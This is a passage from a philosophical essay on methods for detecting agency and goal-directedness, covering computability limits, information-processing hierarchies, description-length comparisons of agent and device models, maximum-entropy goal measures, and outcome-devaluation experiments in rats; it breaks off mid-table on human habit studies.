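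Such a machine is easy to construct. Suppose the longest run in the experiment has 1,000 inputs. The second machine has all the states of the first plus a counter, so it can copy the first machine for 1,000 inputs and then reverse every response. Similarly, an hour's record of a bacterium steering toward sugar is compatible with a bacterium that steers for an hour and then swims at random for the rest of its life.

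Moore's theorem and Block's example raise different problems. No behavioural test within the hour can distinguish Block's machine from a person, even though the machine is unintelligent. Moore's two machines do behave differently, and a longer test would reveal the difference. His theorem is therefore consistent with the view that the behaviour function determines whether a system is an agent. It shows only that a finite record cannot establish that function with certainty.

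If a machine is known to have at most n states, an investigator can determine its behaviour function by trying every input sequence of length 2n − 1 on fresh copies. For the thermostat with three temperature bands and two states, this means 27 sequences of three readings each. For a machine with twenty states and two inputs, it means 2³⁹ sequences, or about 550 billion. No known limit for a living cell is low enough to make such an experiment feasible.

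All science that relies on finitely many observations faces the same uncertainty. Biologists have no reason to expect a hidden counter in a bacterium, so they can treat that rival description as improbable, as in Bayesian comparisons of descriptions. Moore's theorem is a strong objection to a rule that is supposed to give certainty from a record, but it is hardly an objection if the rule only has to give good evidence.

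### Rice's theorem

An investigator who had the system's complete program would not need to infer its behaviour from a record, but there might still be no general procedure for sorting agents from non-agents. In 1953 Henry Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on the function a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. According to the theorem, no step-by-step procedure correctly determines, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind.

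Suppose that agency is a property of this kind. Let A be a program that counts as agential, and suppose that a program which never responds to anything does not. Given any program P, an investigator can write a new program, Q, that first runs P and then, if P finishes, does whatever A does. If P finishes, Q computes the same function as A and is agential. If P runs forever, Q never responds and is not agential. A procedure that could sort every program would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes. It would compute the halting function, which no Turing machine can do. (If a program that never responds does count as agential, the same argument works with a non-agential program in place of A.)

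Rice's theorem applies to agency only if agency depends on the behaviour function alone, and Block's example gives us reason to doubt that. The theorem does not cover properties that depend on how a program works, and some of these are easy to check, such as whether a program is more than a hundred lines long. So anyone who accepts that the lookup robot is not an agent, although it behaves exactly like one, cannot also cite Rice's theorem to show that no procedure could identify agents.

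Rice's theorem also concerns programs that can use unlimited memory. It does not cover the 256 tables, or any machine with finitely many states if the investigator has a complete list of its transitions. An engineer can find out whether a thermostat can ever turn the heating on by following the transitions from its starting state until no new states appear. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that agency is undecidable for such machines, though some of their properties may still be undecidable. Nor does it apply to an organism if only finitely many of the organism's states matter to its behaviour.

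Even for unrestricted programs, the theorem rules out only a procedure that always gives an answer and is never wrong. It allows a procedure that sorts most programs correctly and returns "undecided" for the rest, which could be very useful.

### Three classes of information processing

If Block is right that internal processes matter, a rule has to specify which ones. In a related debate about cognition, Fred Adams proposed that only states with conceptual content make behaviour cognitive rather than a mere response to the senses. Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, rejects this sharp line as arbitrary and argues that states can be directed at something to different degrees, depending on how far into the future they reach. To apply either proposal to a bacterium, we must first decide whether its states are about anything, which is nearly as hard as deciding whether it acts.

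Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, try to avoid such questions by looking only at how a system transforms its inputs. They distinguish three classes of system and say that belonging to the third is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

A Class I system is reactive and has no memory. If I(t) is its input at time t and R(t) its output,

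R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t),

where ε(t) is random noise and α(t) is a gain, a number by which the system multiplies the input. The gain may vary over time but must not depend on the input. Apart from the noise, someone who knows the gain can work back from the output to the input. An ordinary resistor is an example.

In a Class II system,

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t),

where T is a fixed transformation that can filter the input, compare it with a threshold or otherwise change it so that the output no longer reveals what the input was. Class II systems can have internal states and therefore memory, but the law that governs them stays the same. Kagan and colleagues suggest that some people with blindsight may show this kind of processing. These people have damage to the visual cortex and can respond to things they are not aware of seeing.

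In a Class III system, the transformation itself changes:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ,

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ).

The rule G takes a system's current transformation and output and gives the transformation the system will apply to its next input. Systems that follow such a rule include recurrent neural networks and biological neural circuits.

Thermostats are hard to fit into these classes. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" for controllers that switch between fully on and fully off. They may mean that an on/off thermostat has a single threshold and no memory, while a bang-bang thermostat has two thresholds and stores whether the heating is on. Even then, the single-threshold device does not satisfy the Class I equation, because knowing that it has turned the heating on is not enough to tell whether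 the room is at 12 degrees or 17. Kagan and colleagues also list thresholds among the Class II operations.

The simulated thermostat satisfies the equation because it alternates between two gains according to an external clock, which runs independently of the input signal. A real thermostat switches in response to the temperature.

The underlying problem is that the classes combine two separate properties, whether a device has memory and whether one can recover its input from its output. As a result, neither a single-threshold thermostat nor a device that reports a running total fits the hierarchy well. The thermostat has no memory, yet one cannot recover its input. The other device has memory, but its input is easy to recover. If its outputs are 2, 5 and 10, its inputs were 2, 3 and 5.

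Class III is the important one for agency, and whether a system belongs to it depends on how we describe the system. Suppose a device stores a number w and, given an input I, outputs wI. It then replaces w with w + 0.5wI. If w starts at 1 and every input is 1, the first three outputs are 1, 1.5 and 2.25. The device multiplies its input by a different number each time, and the change depends on its own last output, so it fits the equations for Class III. But we can also describe the same device, with the same outputs, by counting w as its state. It then follows one fixed rule, which is to output the state times the input and add half of that output to the state. Because the rule is fixed, the device belongs to Class II under this description.

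The same approach works for any system that fits the Class III equations, because G is fixed. If we count the current transformation as part of the state, G becomes part of a fixed law. If a further rule changes G, we can count G as part of the state too.

Redescription can also move a system up to Class III. The two-threshold thermostat responds to a temperature between its thresholds in one way after "on" and in another after "off". If we count these as two transformations, its last output determines which one it applies next, as in Class III. The same is true of one of Kagan and colleagues' own Class II examples, the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. In their equations, the output current helps to determine the resistance that the next input meets. They keep the memristor in Class II by treating what changes as a state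 under a fixed law, the same redescription that moves the number-storing device down from Class III.

The best reply is that some of these differences can be measured, whatever we call the variables. Kagan and colleagues simulated an ordinary memristor and an adaptive version in which slow averages of past activity adjust the strength and baseline of the input. They fed an oscillating signal to both and plotted output against input. Once settled, the ordinary memristor retraced the same loop on every cycle, while the adaptive version's loop gradually moved. In another test, they raised the signal's frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the gain in successive windows of about four seconds. The ordinary memristor's gain settled to a constant, but the adaptive version's rose markedly after about thirty seconds.

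Kagan and colleagues could therefore define Class III by whether a system's own activity slowly changes how it responds to the same pattern of inputs. The two-threshold thermostat would then fail, since it always responds to the same sequence of temperatures in the same way, while the number-storing device would pass however we described it.

This is an improvement, but someone still has to decide how slow the change must be and how long to watch. The ordinary memristor's gain also drifts before it settles, so a short enough experiment would make it look adaptive. Abel and colleagues have choices like these in mind when they call adaptation frame-dependent. Kagan and colleagues reject that view because it would make agency a matter of perspective.

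The revised test also admits things that nobody regards as agents, such as a torch that dims as use drains its battery. The torch is not a counterexample, because Kagan and colleagues claim only a necessary condition. A counterexample would be an agent that fails the test. One candidate is an animal that hatches with all its skills, chases prey around obstacles and never changes how it responds to anything. Its behaviour would follow a fixed law with a short memory, which puts it in Class II, but its hunting could plausibly still count as action. Kagan and colleagues say that a thermostat "merely reacts" and cannot evaluate alternatives. That may be a good reason to exclude the thermostat, but evaluating alternatives is different from changing over time, since a system can compare alternatives by a fixed method or change slowly without comparing anything.

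### Agency as deliberation

Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, agrees with Block that it matters who settled the responses in advance. In organisms, natural selection takes the place of the programmers, and Desmond describes it as a long process of "pre-decision". If ancestors that fled from a certain shape left more offspring, their descendants may flee from it automatically, and selection rather than the individual animal explains the response. On his account, agency begins where selection has not fixed a response to a type of stimulus and the organism has to settle on one itself.

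Desmond's model of deliberation is a judge sentencing a guilty defendant. She has not fixed the sentence beforehand, and she weighs the circumstances before deciding. A judge who must reduce the sentence by 25 percent if three criteria apply and by 30 percent if four do is only calculating, and whoever wrote the rules did the deliberating. Desmond likewise does not count maximising a given utility function as deliberation, because the weights and the decision rule already determine the choice.

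Desmond's animal example is a gazelle that is feeding when a lion approaches. It has inherited mechanisms for feeding and for fleeing, and when the lion is at a certain distance, they pull in opposite directions with about equal strength. The gazelle hesitates. It may move its head to see better, or walk a little way off to find out whether the lion follows, and eventually it runs or goes back to feeding. Desmond compares this to symmetry breaking in physics. Above a certain temperature, the atomic magnets in a piece of iron point in random directions, but when the iron cools, those in each region line up in one direction.

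Desmond raises an objection against his own account, that a rock balanced on a cliff edge also "breaks a symmetry" when a light wind tips it over one side. He replies that an external force determines which way the rock falls, and that Newton's laws fix its response to the force in advance. But physical laws govern the gazelle's nerves as well, and Desmond agrees that some outside input always tips the balance. He says the relevant difference is whether the organism itself or an external designing principle accounts for how it processes the input. This reasonably distinguishes the gazelle from a robot lawnmower, but it doesn't exclude the rock, which nothing designed. To do that, the account must also require that the system have goals to weigh, so it still depends on the questions about norms that it was meant to make less central.

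A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a type of stimulus. The same encounter can be described as a predator approaching a feeding gazelle, which has happened countless times, or as this lion at 63 metres, with this degree of hunger and these companions nearby, which no gazelle has ever faced. Selection could have fixed a response to the first type of situation but not to the second.

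Selection could also have fixed how a gazelle weighs its goals. Suppose gazelles inherit a tendency to flee when a lion comes closer than 100 − 10h metres, where h measures hunger from 0 to 5. A well-fed gazelle would flee at 100 metres and a starving one at 50. A gazelle with h at 3.7 would flee at 63 metres, even if none of its ancestors had ever been exactly that hungry. The inherited formula settles the conflict between the gazelle's goals. Desmond's account then implies that the gazelle is calculating, although it might look to an observer exactly like an animal that is deliberating.

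Desmond accepts that the verdict on the gazelle depends on further details, such as its hunger, its fitness and whether it has young nearby. He concludes that there are no universal rules for attributing agency, and that an observer has to weigh the evidence for each piece of behaviour. He also suggests that if there were a rule for classifying stimulus-response patterns regardless of the organism and its surroundings, the behaviour function would be computable. This does not follow, because a rule that classifies patterns need not be able to generate them. For example, the rule that labels every pattern agential is trivial, yet it also applies to an imaginary system that responds to each number n with h(n), the value of the uncomputable halting function.

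Desmond's account gives a better reason for doubting that there is such a rule. Two animals could have the same table of responses, even if selection shaped every response in the first animal and the second settled some of its responses for itself. On his view they would differ in agency, so a rule would also need information about how each table arose.

Desmond uses peahens choosing mates to show what that evidence might look like. Researchers have identified at least seven features of a peacock that affect the choice, including the number of eyespots on his train, its length and the frequency at which his feathers vibrate. A peacock with too few eyespots or no blue-green colour is almost certain to be rejected, but no single feature guarantees acceptance. Peahens also seem to be choosier than differences in the males' fitness would explain. Desmond takes this as evidence that the peahen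 is making her own judgement, though later findings could overturn it.

The evidence is weak. Even if each of the seven features had only two values, there would be 128 combinations, and an inherited mechanism could respond to any set of them without any single feature being decisive. Excess choosiness also would not show that the individual peahen had settled anything. Selection can favour a rough preference that also responds to irrelevant details, and all the birds that inherit it would respond to the same ones.

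Desmond leaves the verdict on *E. coli* open. Its receptors for different substances can give conflicting signals. For example, ribose attracts the cell through one receptor, while leucine repels it through another. When the signals conflict, the cell may pause. The receptors influence one another within arrays, so an array's exact composition can affect which signal prevails. Desmond asks whether selection determined that composition or whether it is peculiar to the individual cell.

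An experimenter could put genetically identical cells into the same conflicting gradients. If they all went the same way, this would suggest that their inherited machinery had determined the response. Random scatter would not support the case for agency either, since Desmond classes a choice without decisive input as noise. He needs each cell to respond consistently, but in a way that depends on its own array. Even then, the array might differ from its neighbours' only because of accidents in how the cell grew, and it is hard to see why such accidents should make the outcome the cell's own decision.

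## Comparing an agent description with a mechanical description

An observer can ask whether an agent description or a mechanical description better accounts for what a system did, instead of looking for a yes-or-no rule. The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned it into a calculation.

Orseau and colleagues begin with examples from Dennett. Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "heat when it's too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near the set temperature". Their example of a game-playing computer is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well without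 searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

### From two descriptions to a probability

A device description maps a system's history directly to the probabilities of its next output. An agent description consists of a goal, a model of the environment and a way of choosing actions to achieve the goal. Orseau and colleagues represent the goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each history. Their agents can make mistakes. They take one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε.

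Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives every description a weight. One option is a weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a description ℓ bits long, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The observer then multiplies each weight by the probability that the description gives to the recorded outputs, and adds up the results separately for devices and agents. Let D be the total for devices and A the total for agents. If the observer started out thinking that "device" and "agent" were equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

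P(agent | record) = A/(A + D).

For example, if A is 0.03 and D is 0.01, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.75. A long description can still be more probable than the short ones, but only if it predicts the record much better.

### The grid-world trials

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chose the triangle's path. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which might be a wall, an empty space or one of the balloons. This makes 24 combinations, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) ways to assign one of four moves to each combination. The agent descriptions had only four goals, one for each balloon.

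Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a family of descriptions gave to the whole path. Lower scores are better. The odds are calculated from the scores, and each difference of 1 between two scores multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
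| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Changing to another balloon on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

The triangle took 66 steps on the roundabout route when 36 would have been enough, yet this route gave stronger odds for "agent" than the direct route to the magenta balloon. A longer path can provide more evidence even if the triangle pursues its goal less well, so the odds measure how strong the evidence is, not how much agency the system has.

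For the path that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues used agent descriptions that could switch goals. With fixed goals, the agent score was 92.14, which would have given odds of about a trillion to 1 in favour of "device". The verdict on this path therefore depended on whether the observer had allowed for agents that switch goals.

Neither family describes the random moves well. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score about 138.6, better than either family. The odds of 12 to 1 mean only that the device descriptions fitted slightly less badly. The method assumes that every path comes from one family or the other, so it cannot give the answer "neither".

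### A rule that reverses the verdict

A smaller, made-up example shows how much can depend on the length of the descriptions. A system moves around a 4 by 4 grid, one cell at a time, and stays where it is if it pushes against the outer wall. From any cell it moves right until the wall stops it, then up. In the top right corner it keeps pushing upward.

A full table lists one of four moves for each of the 16 cells. Each move takes 2 bits to specify, so the table takes 32 bits. An agent description could instead specify a goal, the top right corner, and a planner that finds a shortest route and breaks ties in a fixed way. Naming one of 16 cells takes 4 bits. If the planner takes another 10, the agent description takes 14 bits.

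Both descriptions fit every move, so only their lengths affect the comparison. The mechanical description has a weight of 2^(−32) and the agent description has a weight of 2^(−14), so the odds are 2¹⁸ to 1, or 262,144 to 1, in favour of the agent description.

Then someone notices that the system follows the rule "go right unless there is a wall in the way, in which case go up". If this rule takes 12 bits, the odds become 4 to 1 against the agent description, even though the system behaves exactly as before. The verdict changed because the relative length of the two best descriptions changed, not because of computability, since the table, the planner and the rule are all computable.

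An observer can seldom be sure that no shorter rule exists. In a general-purpose programming language, no procedure finds the shortest program for every possible output. A verdict of "agent" is therefore provisional, because it rests only on the descriptions the observer has considered.

### The choice of coding language

The result of this comparison depends on the language used for the descriptions. The example simply assumed that the planner took 10 bits. In a language with a built-in planner, the agent description needs only the 4 bits for the goal, and it beats the 12-bit rule by 256 to 1. Orseau and colleagues made a similar choice in their trials, where each balloon had a weight of one quarter and planning added no bits. A language with a built-in command for turning at walls would favour the mechanical rule instead.

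The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which implies that the length of the shortest description differs between any two general-purpose programming languages by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. The reply works when one description predicts better than the other, because with a long enough record its advantage will exceed any fixed amount. But in the grid example both descriptions predict every move, so further moves make no difference, and a fixed amount of 10 bits is enough to reverse the verdict.

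The theorem also implies, awkwardly, that an agent description can never beat a device description by more than a fixed amount, as Orseau and colleagues point out. A general-purpose language can express a planner, so an observer can always describe an agent as a device by writing a program that contains the planner and the goal and maps inputs to outputs. In the grid example, the devices would include a 14-bit program of this kind, so the agent description would lose its whole lead of 2¹⁸ to 1 even before anyone found the 12-bit rule.

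To avoid this, Orseau and colleagues suggest a "speed prior", which also lowers the weight of descriptions that take a long time to compute. But if the time agents spend planning is not counted, almost everything may then look like an agent. They therefore propose counting each bit of a goal's description twice. This may be a sensible repair, but the concept of agency gives us no reason to count the bits twice rather than three times.

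Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer. They call the probability subjective, and suggest that the weights could also reflect the observer's computing power and background knowledge. A speed penalty makes sense for people, but not for observers like the Martians whom Dennett imagined predicting human behaviour from physics alone.

### How much behaviour is enough

Short records also cause trouble. Suppose the observer has seen the grid system make only three moves, all to the right, starting from the bottom left. A quarter of all tables have "right" for the first cell, a quarter of those have it for the second, and a quarter of those have it for the third, so the tables that fit have a total weight of 2^(−6). If the planner goes right first, the same moves fit four goals, the cells of the right-hand column. At 14 bits each, these goals have a total weight of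 2^(−12), so the odds are 64 to 1 for "device".

After the trip to the corner, including the first upward push there, the observer has seen the response in seven cells. Only one goal still fits, and the two descriptions have equal totals of 2^(−14). Once the observer has seen all 16 cells, the agent description leads by 2¹⁸ to 1 if nobody has thought of the 12-bit rule.

The agent description's length counts against it at first, but it gains support by correctly predicting moves in new cells. Watching the same trip a hundred times would not favour it, since any table that fits the first trip also fits the rest. A short or repetitive record is therefore weak evidence that the system is a device, and starting the system from new places would provide a better test.

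### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions based on a goal with chance, instead of with predictions from a mechanical description. In its main example, a mouse sees cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or right, and then moves left or right. The mouse is goal-directed toward the cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is trying to get the cheese" predicts its moves better than chance.

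To make this hypothesis precise, MacDermott and colleagues consider every success rate the mouse could have. For each rate they take the most random way of behaving that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) For a single choice, this adds a factor β for competence to the maximum entropy rule for inferring rewards, so an action of expected utility u has a probability proportional to e^(βu). They then choose the β that best predicts the actual moves. If π_β is the predicted probability of the mouse's choice and k is the number of options, the score is

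MEG = max over β of E[log π_β − log(1/k)],

where E is the average over what the mouse actually does. The second term subtracts the score of a random guess. If there are several decisions, the differences for each are added together before taking the average.

For one choice between two options, suppose the mouse gets the cheese with probability p, whichever side it is on. The best prediction is then p itself, and the score in bits is

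MEG = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A mouse that succeeds 50 percent of the time scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. At 90 percent it scores about 1 − 0.14 − 0.33 = 0.53, and at 100 percent it scores 1. MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for 80 percent using natural logarithms, which is about 0.28 bits and agrees with the formula.

Multiplying all the utilities by ten does not affect the score, because a smaller β makes up for it. The score is zero if the system's choices cannot influence the goal. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a mouse facing ten such choices can score up to 10 bits. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90 percent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because a negative β predicts its moves equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

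This measure can give a different result from a comparison of descriptions. In the 4 by 4 grid, discovering the 12-bit rule would not change the score, because the score depends only on the system's behaviour, the environment and the goal. A simple reactive device can therefore score highly if it reliably brings about the outcome in question. A high score shows that a goal predicts the behaviour better than chance, but a shorter mechanical rule might predict it just as well.

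MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4 by 10 grid where the system has to reach a corner while a wind blows it toward a cliff. As they made the system's moves more random, the score fell toward zero. The score for the actual goal also fell when they tested systems that behaved optimally and enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. More ways of behaving did well with a larger goal, so success was weaker evidence that a system was trying to reach it.

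But when an algorithm searched for the goal that gave the highest score, the score stayed high. The algorithm found a goal that included only the nearest of the goal squares. The optimal route led to those squares, so this narrower goal predicted the moves better than the one for which the behaviour was optimal.

### The choice of candidate goals

CliffWorld is a mild case of a general problem, which is that every deterministic system gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions. For example, a mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time and scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, but it scores 1 bit, the maximum, for the goal of being on the left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem and avoid it by measuring goals only over chosen outcomes, such as the cheese. They mention penalties for complicated goals as an alternative.

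The opposite mistake is to leave out a goal. In the trials with the triangle, the agent descriptions did badly on the path that turned at walls, but "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues informally consider the idea that the triangle is trying to avoid walls, and think it looks less like an agent once someone states its simple reaction to them. They may be right, but the scores do not test this.

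A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all three goals would lead to the same moves. An experimenter can tell them apart by offering bread or a second piece of cheese, but each goal can then be divided further. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

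They also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so random and optimal behaviour look the same. This is less of a problem for the measure. If every choice has the same utility, the score is zero whatever the mouse does, but MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none.

In a harder case, two mice compete for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the best move for each mouse depends on how the other decides, and that the known methods for calculating such strategies quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious practical limit, but a goal could exist even if nobody could calculate a score for it.

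*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system may also fail consistently because it lacks ability, even though it has the goal. For example, a hungry mouse that cannot see or smell the cheese will move at random and score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to estimate a system's abilities first, and then compare its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. The 2026 paper likewise starts with tests of ability. It then changes the environment without making the task harder, and looks for information about the goal in the system's internal activity.

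### Formalising the intentional stance

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) examine which descriptions of a system in terms of goals and beliefs are possible at all. They pair the system's complete behaviour function with an imagined environment that sends a signal when the system succeeds. This environment represents both what the system "believes" about its surroundings and what it "wants". An observer may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if no other behaviour would give a higher probability of succeeding at least once in that environment.

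They prove that every system has at least one such description, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some imagined environment if and only if the system is deterministic. For a deterministic system, the observer can imagine an environment in which a single departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. The observer would then describe a thermostat as believing that it must click exactly when it does. This goal permits only one behaviour, like a reward for following one particular table and unlike the zero reward.

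McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to the method of Orseau and colleagues. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle. The theorem shows that finding a goal that makes a system's behaviour optimal is not enough to identify it as an agent. But comparing description lengths could still work, because the imagined environment has to contain the system's whole table, which lengthens the agent description. In the 4 by 4 grid, the goal "do exactly what this table lists" would take 32 bits, plus 10 for the planner. The table alone would take 32 bits, so it would be favoured by 2¹⁰ to 1.

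This reply brings back the problem of choosing a language. McGregor and colleagues do not offer a way to rank descriptions, which they call a crucial missing part of their framework. They suspect that the answer may lie in the limits on what real systems can remember and calculate. For an agent without memory, for example, random behaviour can be uniquely optimal. Suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns, she leaves too early, and if she never turns, she misses both. Her best policy is to turn with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

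In this framework, the beliefs attributed to a system can also differ from an observer's estimate of the facts. Suppose that only a system's first success counts, and that it cannot tell room X from room Y. There is a 90 percent chance that it has already succeeded and is in X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it has not yet succeeded and is in Y, where it can succeed only by action B. It should choose B, as though it were certain of being in Y, the less likely room.

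Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives conditions for interpreting a system as solving a POMDP, a decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only part of the situation. The system's internal states must be interpretable as beliefs that change correctly with each input, and its actions must be optimal given those beliefs. These conditions test whether the agent description is consistent, not whether it predicts better than a mechanical description.

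Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a related result for deterministic systems that keep something within bounds, such as a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They take a set of joint states of the thermostat and the room from which the temperature never leaves that range. An observer can then interpret "heating on" as the belief that the room is in one of the conditions paired with "heating on" in this set. They show that beliefs defined this way always change consistently as new inputs arrive. Every successful regulator therefore has a model of its environment, in the sense that an observer can attribute one to it.

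The model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. A detective's beliefs change with each clue and depend on complicated interactions with her surroundings. Virgo and colleagues think many interesting systems fall between these extremes, but they do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. They suggest that researchers could numerically score different choices of boundary, goal and way of achieving the goal.

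### What a short description is evidence for

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) uses description length in the opposite way. On its account, a system is not an agent if a short formula describes its behaviour, and the shortest description of an agent's life must grow in proportion to time. The system in the 4 by 4 grid would then not be an agent, because either description covers everything it will ever do in only 12 or 14 bits.

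This condition includes systems that should not count as agents. A machine that tosses a fair coin every second produces a record that almost certainly has no short description. So does a thermostat in a room with random draughts, if the record includes the temperatures. The paper also says that the fundamental goal of every living system is to maintain itself. That requirement would have to exclude the coin-tossing machine, because the condition on the record does not.

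Even if a short agent description wins the comparison, a critic can still call it merely a convenient way of talking. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one, especially if we cannot explain its behaviour without that description. The grid example shows how easily such evidence can be overturned. Before anyone noticed the 12-bit rule, the agent description was by far the most useful one available, and people could easily have thought it indispensable.

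## Testing agency by changing what actions bring about

In the 4 by 4 grid, the planner and the rule "go right unless there is a wall in the way, in which case go up" make exactly the same moves, but an experimenter can tell them apart by changing what the controls do. Suppose the experimenter swaps two controls, so that the command "up" moves the system down and "down" moves it up, and gives the system a chance to find this out. A planner will then use "down" to climb to the corner. A system that follows the rule will go right along the bottom row until it reaches the wall, then keep commanding "up" and pushing against the bottom wall.

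Animals present the same difficulty. A rat that presses a lever for food might do so because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. As long as the food is good and the lever works, both explanations predict the same presses. To tell which is right, an experimenter has to spoil the food or change what the lever does.

Such interventions only add histories to the record that would not otherwise have occurred. They do not reveal how the system implements its behaviour function. Block's lookup robot, which works from a list of stored responses, would still pass any experiment of this kind within its time limit. But no real animal or ordinary machine works from such a list, so for them the extra histories are informative.

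### Making the food unattractive

In an outcome devaluation experiment, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive while the rat is away from the lever, either by letting it eat until it wants no more or by injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after it has eaten some pellets. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

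The design goes back to 1981, when *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* reported two experiments with hungry rats. Adams and Dickinson trained the rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then paired the pellets with illness several times. A comparison group also ate pellets and became ill, but at separate times, so they had no reason to link the two. Without this group, a drop in pressing might only mean that rats press less after being ill.

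Suppose both groups pressed 20 times a minute at the end of training. If pressing is a stimulus-response habit, the lever triggers it whether or not the rat still wants the pellets, so both groups should start the test at about the same rate and slow down together as no food arrives. If pressing is goal-directed, the rats that have turned against the pellets should press less from the first minute. The experimenter withholds food during the test because getting a disgusting pellet after pressing could teach a rat to stop, even if pressing were a habit.

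Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 that an animal's behaviour is an intentional action only if it depends on a belief that the behaviour brings about some outcome and on a desire for that outcome. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, give similar conditions for devaluing an outcome to affect behaviour directly. The animal must know that the action produces the outcome, and it must be able to judge the outcome by its current needs and use that judgement in deciding whether to act. Moderately trained rats pass the devaluation test, pressing less for a devalued food than for one they still value.

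The rat could produce this result without any belief about what pressing does. The lever might have become attractive through its association with pellets, and lost its appeal when the pellets did. A separate test of the belief criterion therefore changes the relation between action and outcome without changing the food. For example, the experimenter can deliver food only if the rat does not press. A rat that knows what pressing brings about should learn to hold back, whereas a rat drawn to the lever by its association with food would find this hard.

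A change in a rat's needs does not automatically change what it wants. Rats that had learned to press for a new food while full did not press more when they were later tested hungry, with no food provided. They pressed more if they had eaten the food while hungry before the test. Apparently, they had to learn from experience that the food was worth more when they were hungry. A rat whose pressing is goal-directed can therefore still fail a devaluation test because it has not yet learned that the food's value has changed.

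The amount of training also matters. Adams reported in 1982 that rats keep pressing for a food they no longer want after extensive training. Pressing is also less sensitive to devaluation when food becomes available after certain intervals of time than when it depends on the number of presses. The same rat can therefore pass the test after some training and fail it after more. Devaluation classifies a response at a particular stage of learning, and it would be odd to conclude that the rat stopped being an agent over a few extra sessions.

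### Attempts to produce habits in people

If repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits, it should do so in people too, but researchers have had great trouble showing this. When de Wit and colleagues published their paper, only one experiment had succeeded. In that experiment, from 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one until they had had enough of it. People trained for three days were less likely than those trained for one day to cut back on pressing for that snack.

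De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, the last two of them close repetitions of the successful one.

| Task | People | Amounts of training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Pressing a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
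| Pressing a key for snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days, on average 1,897 or 8,642 presses |
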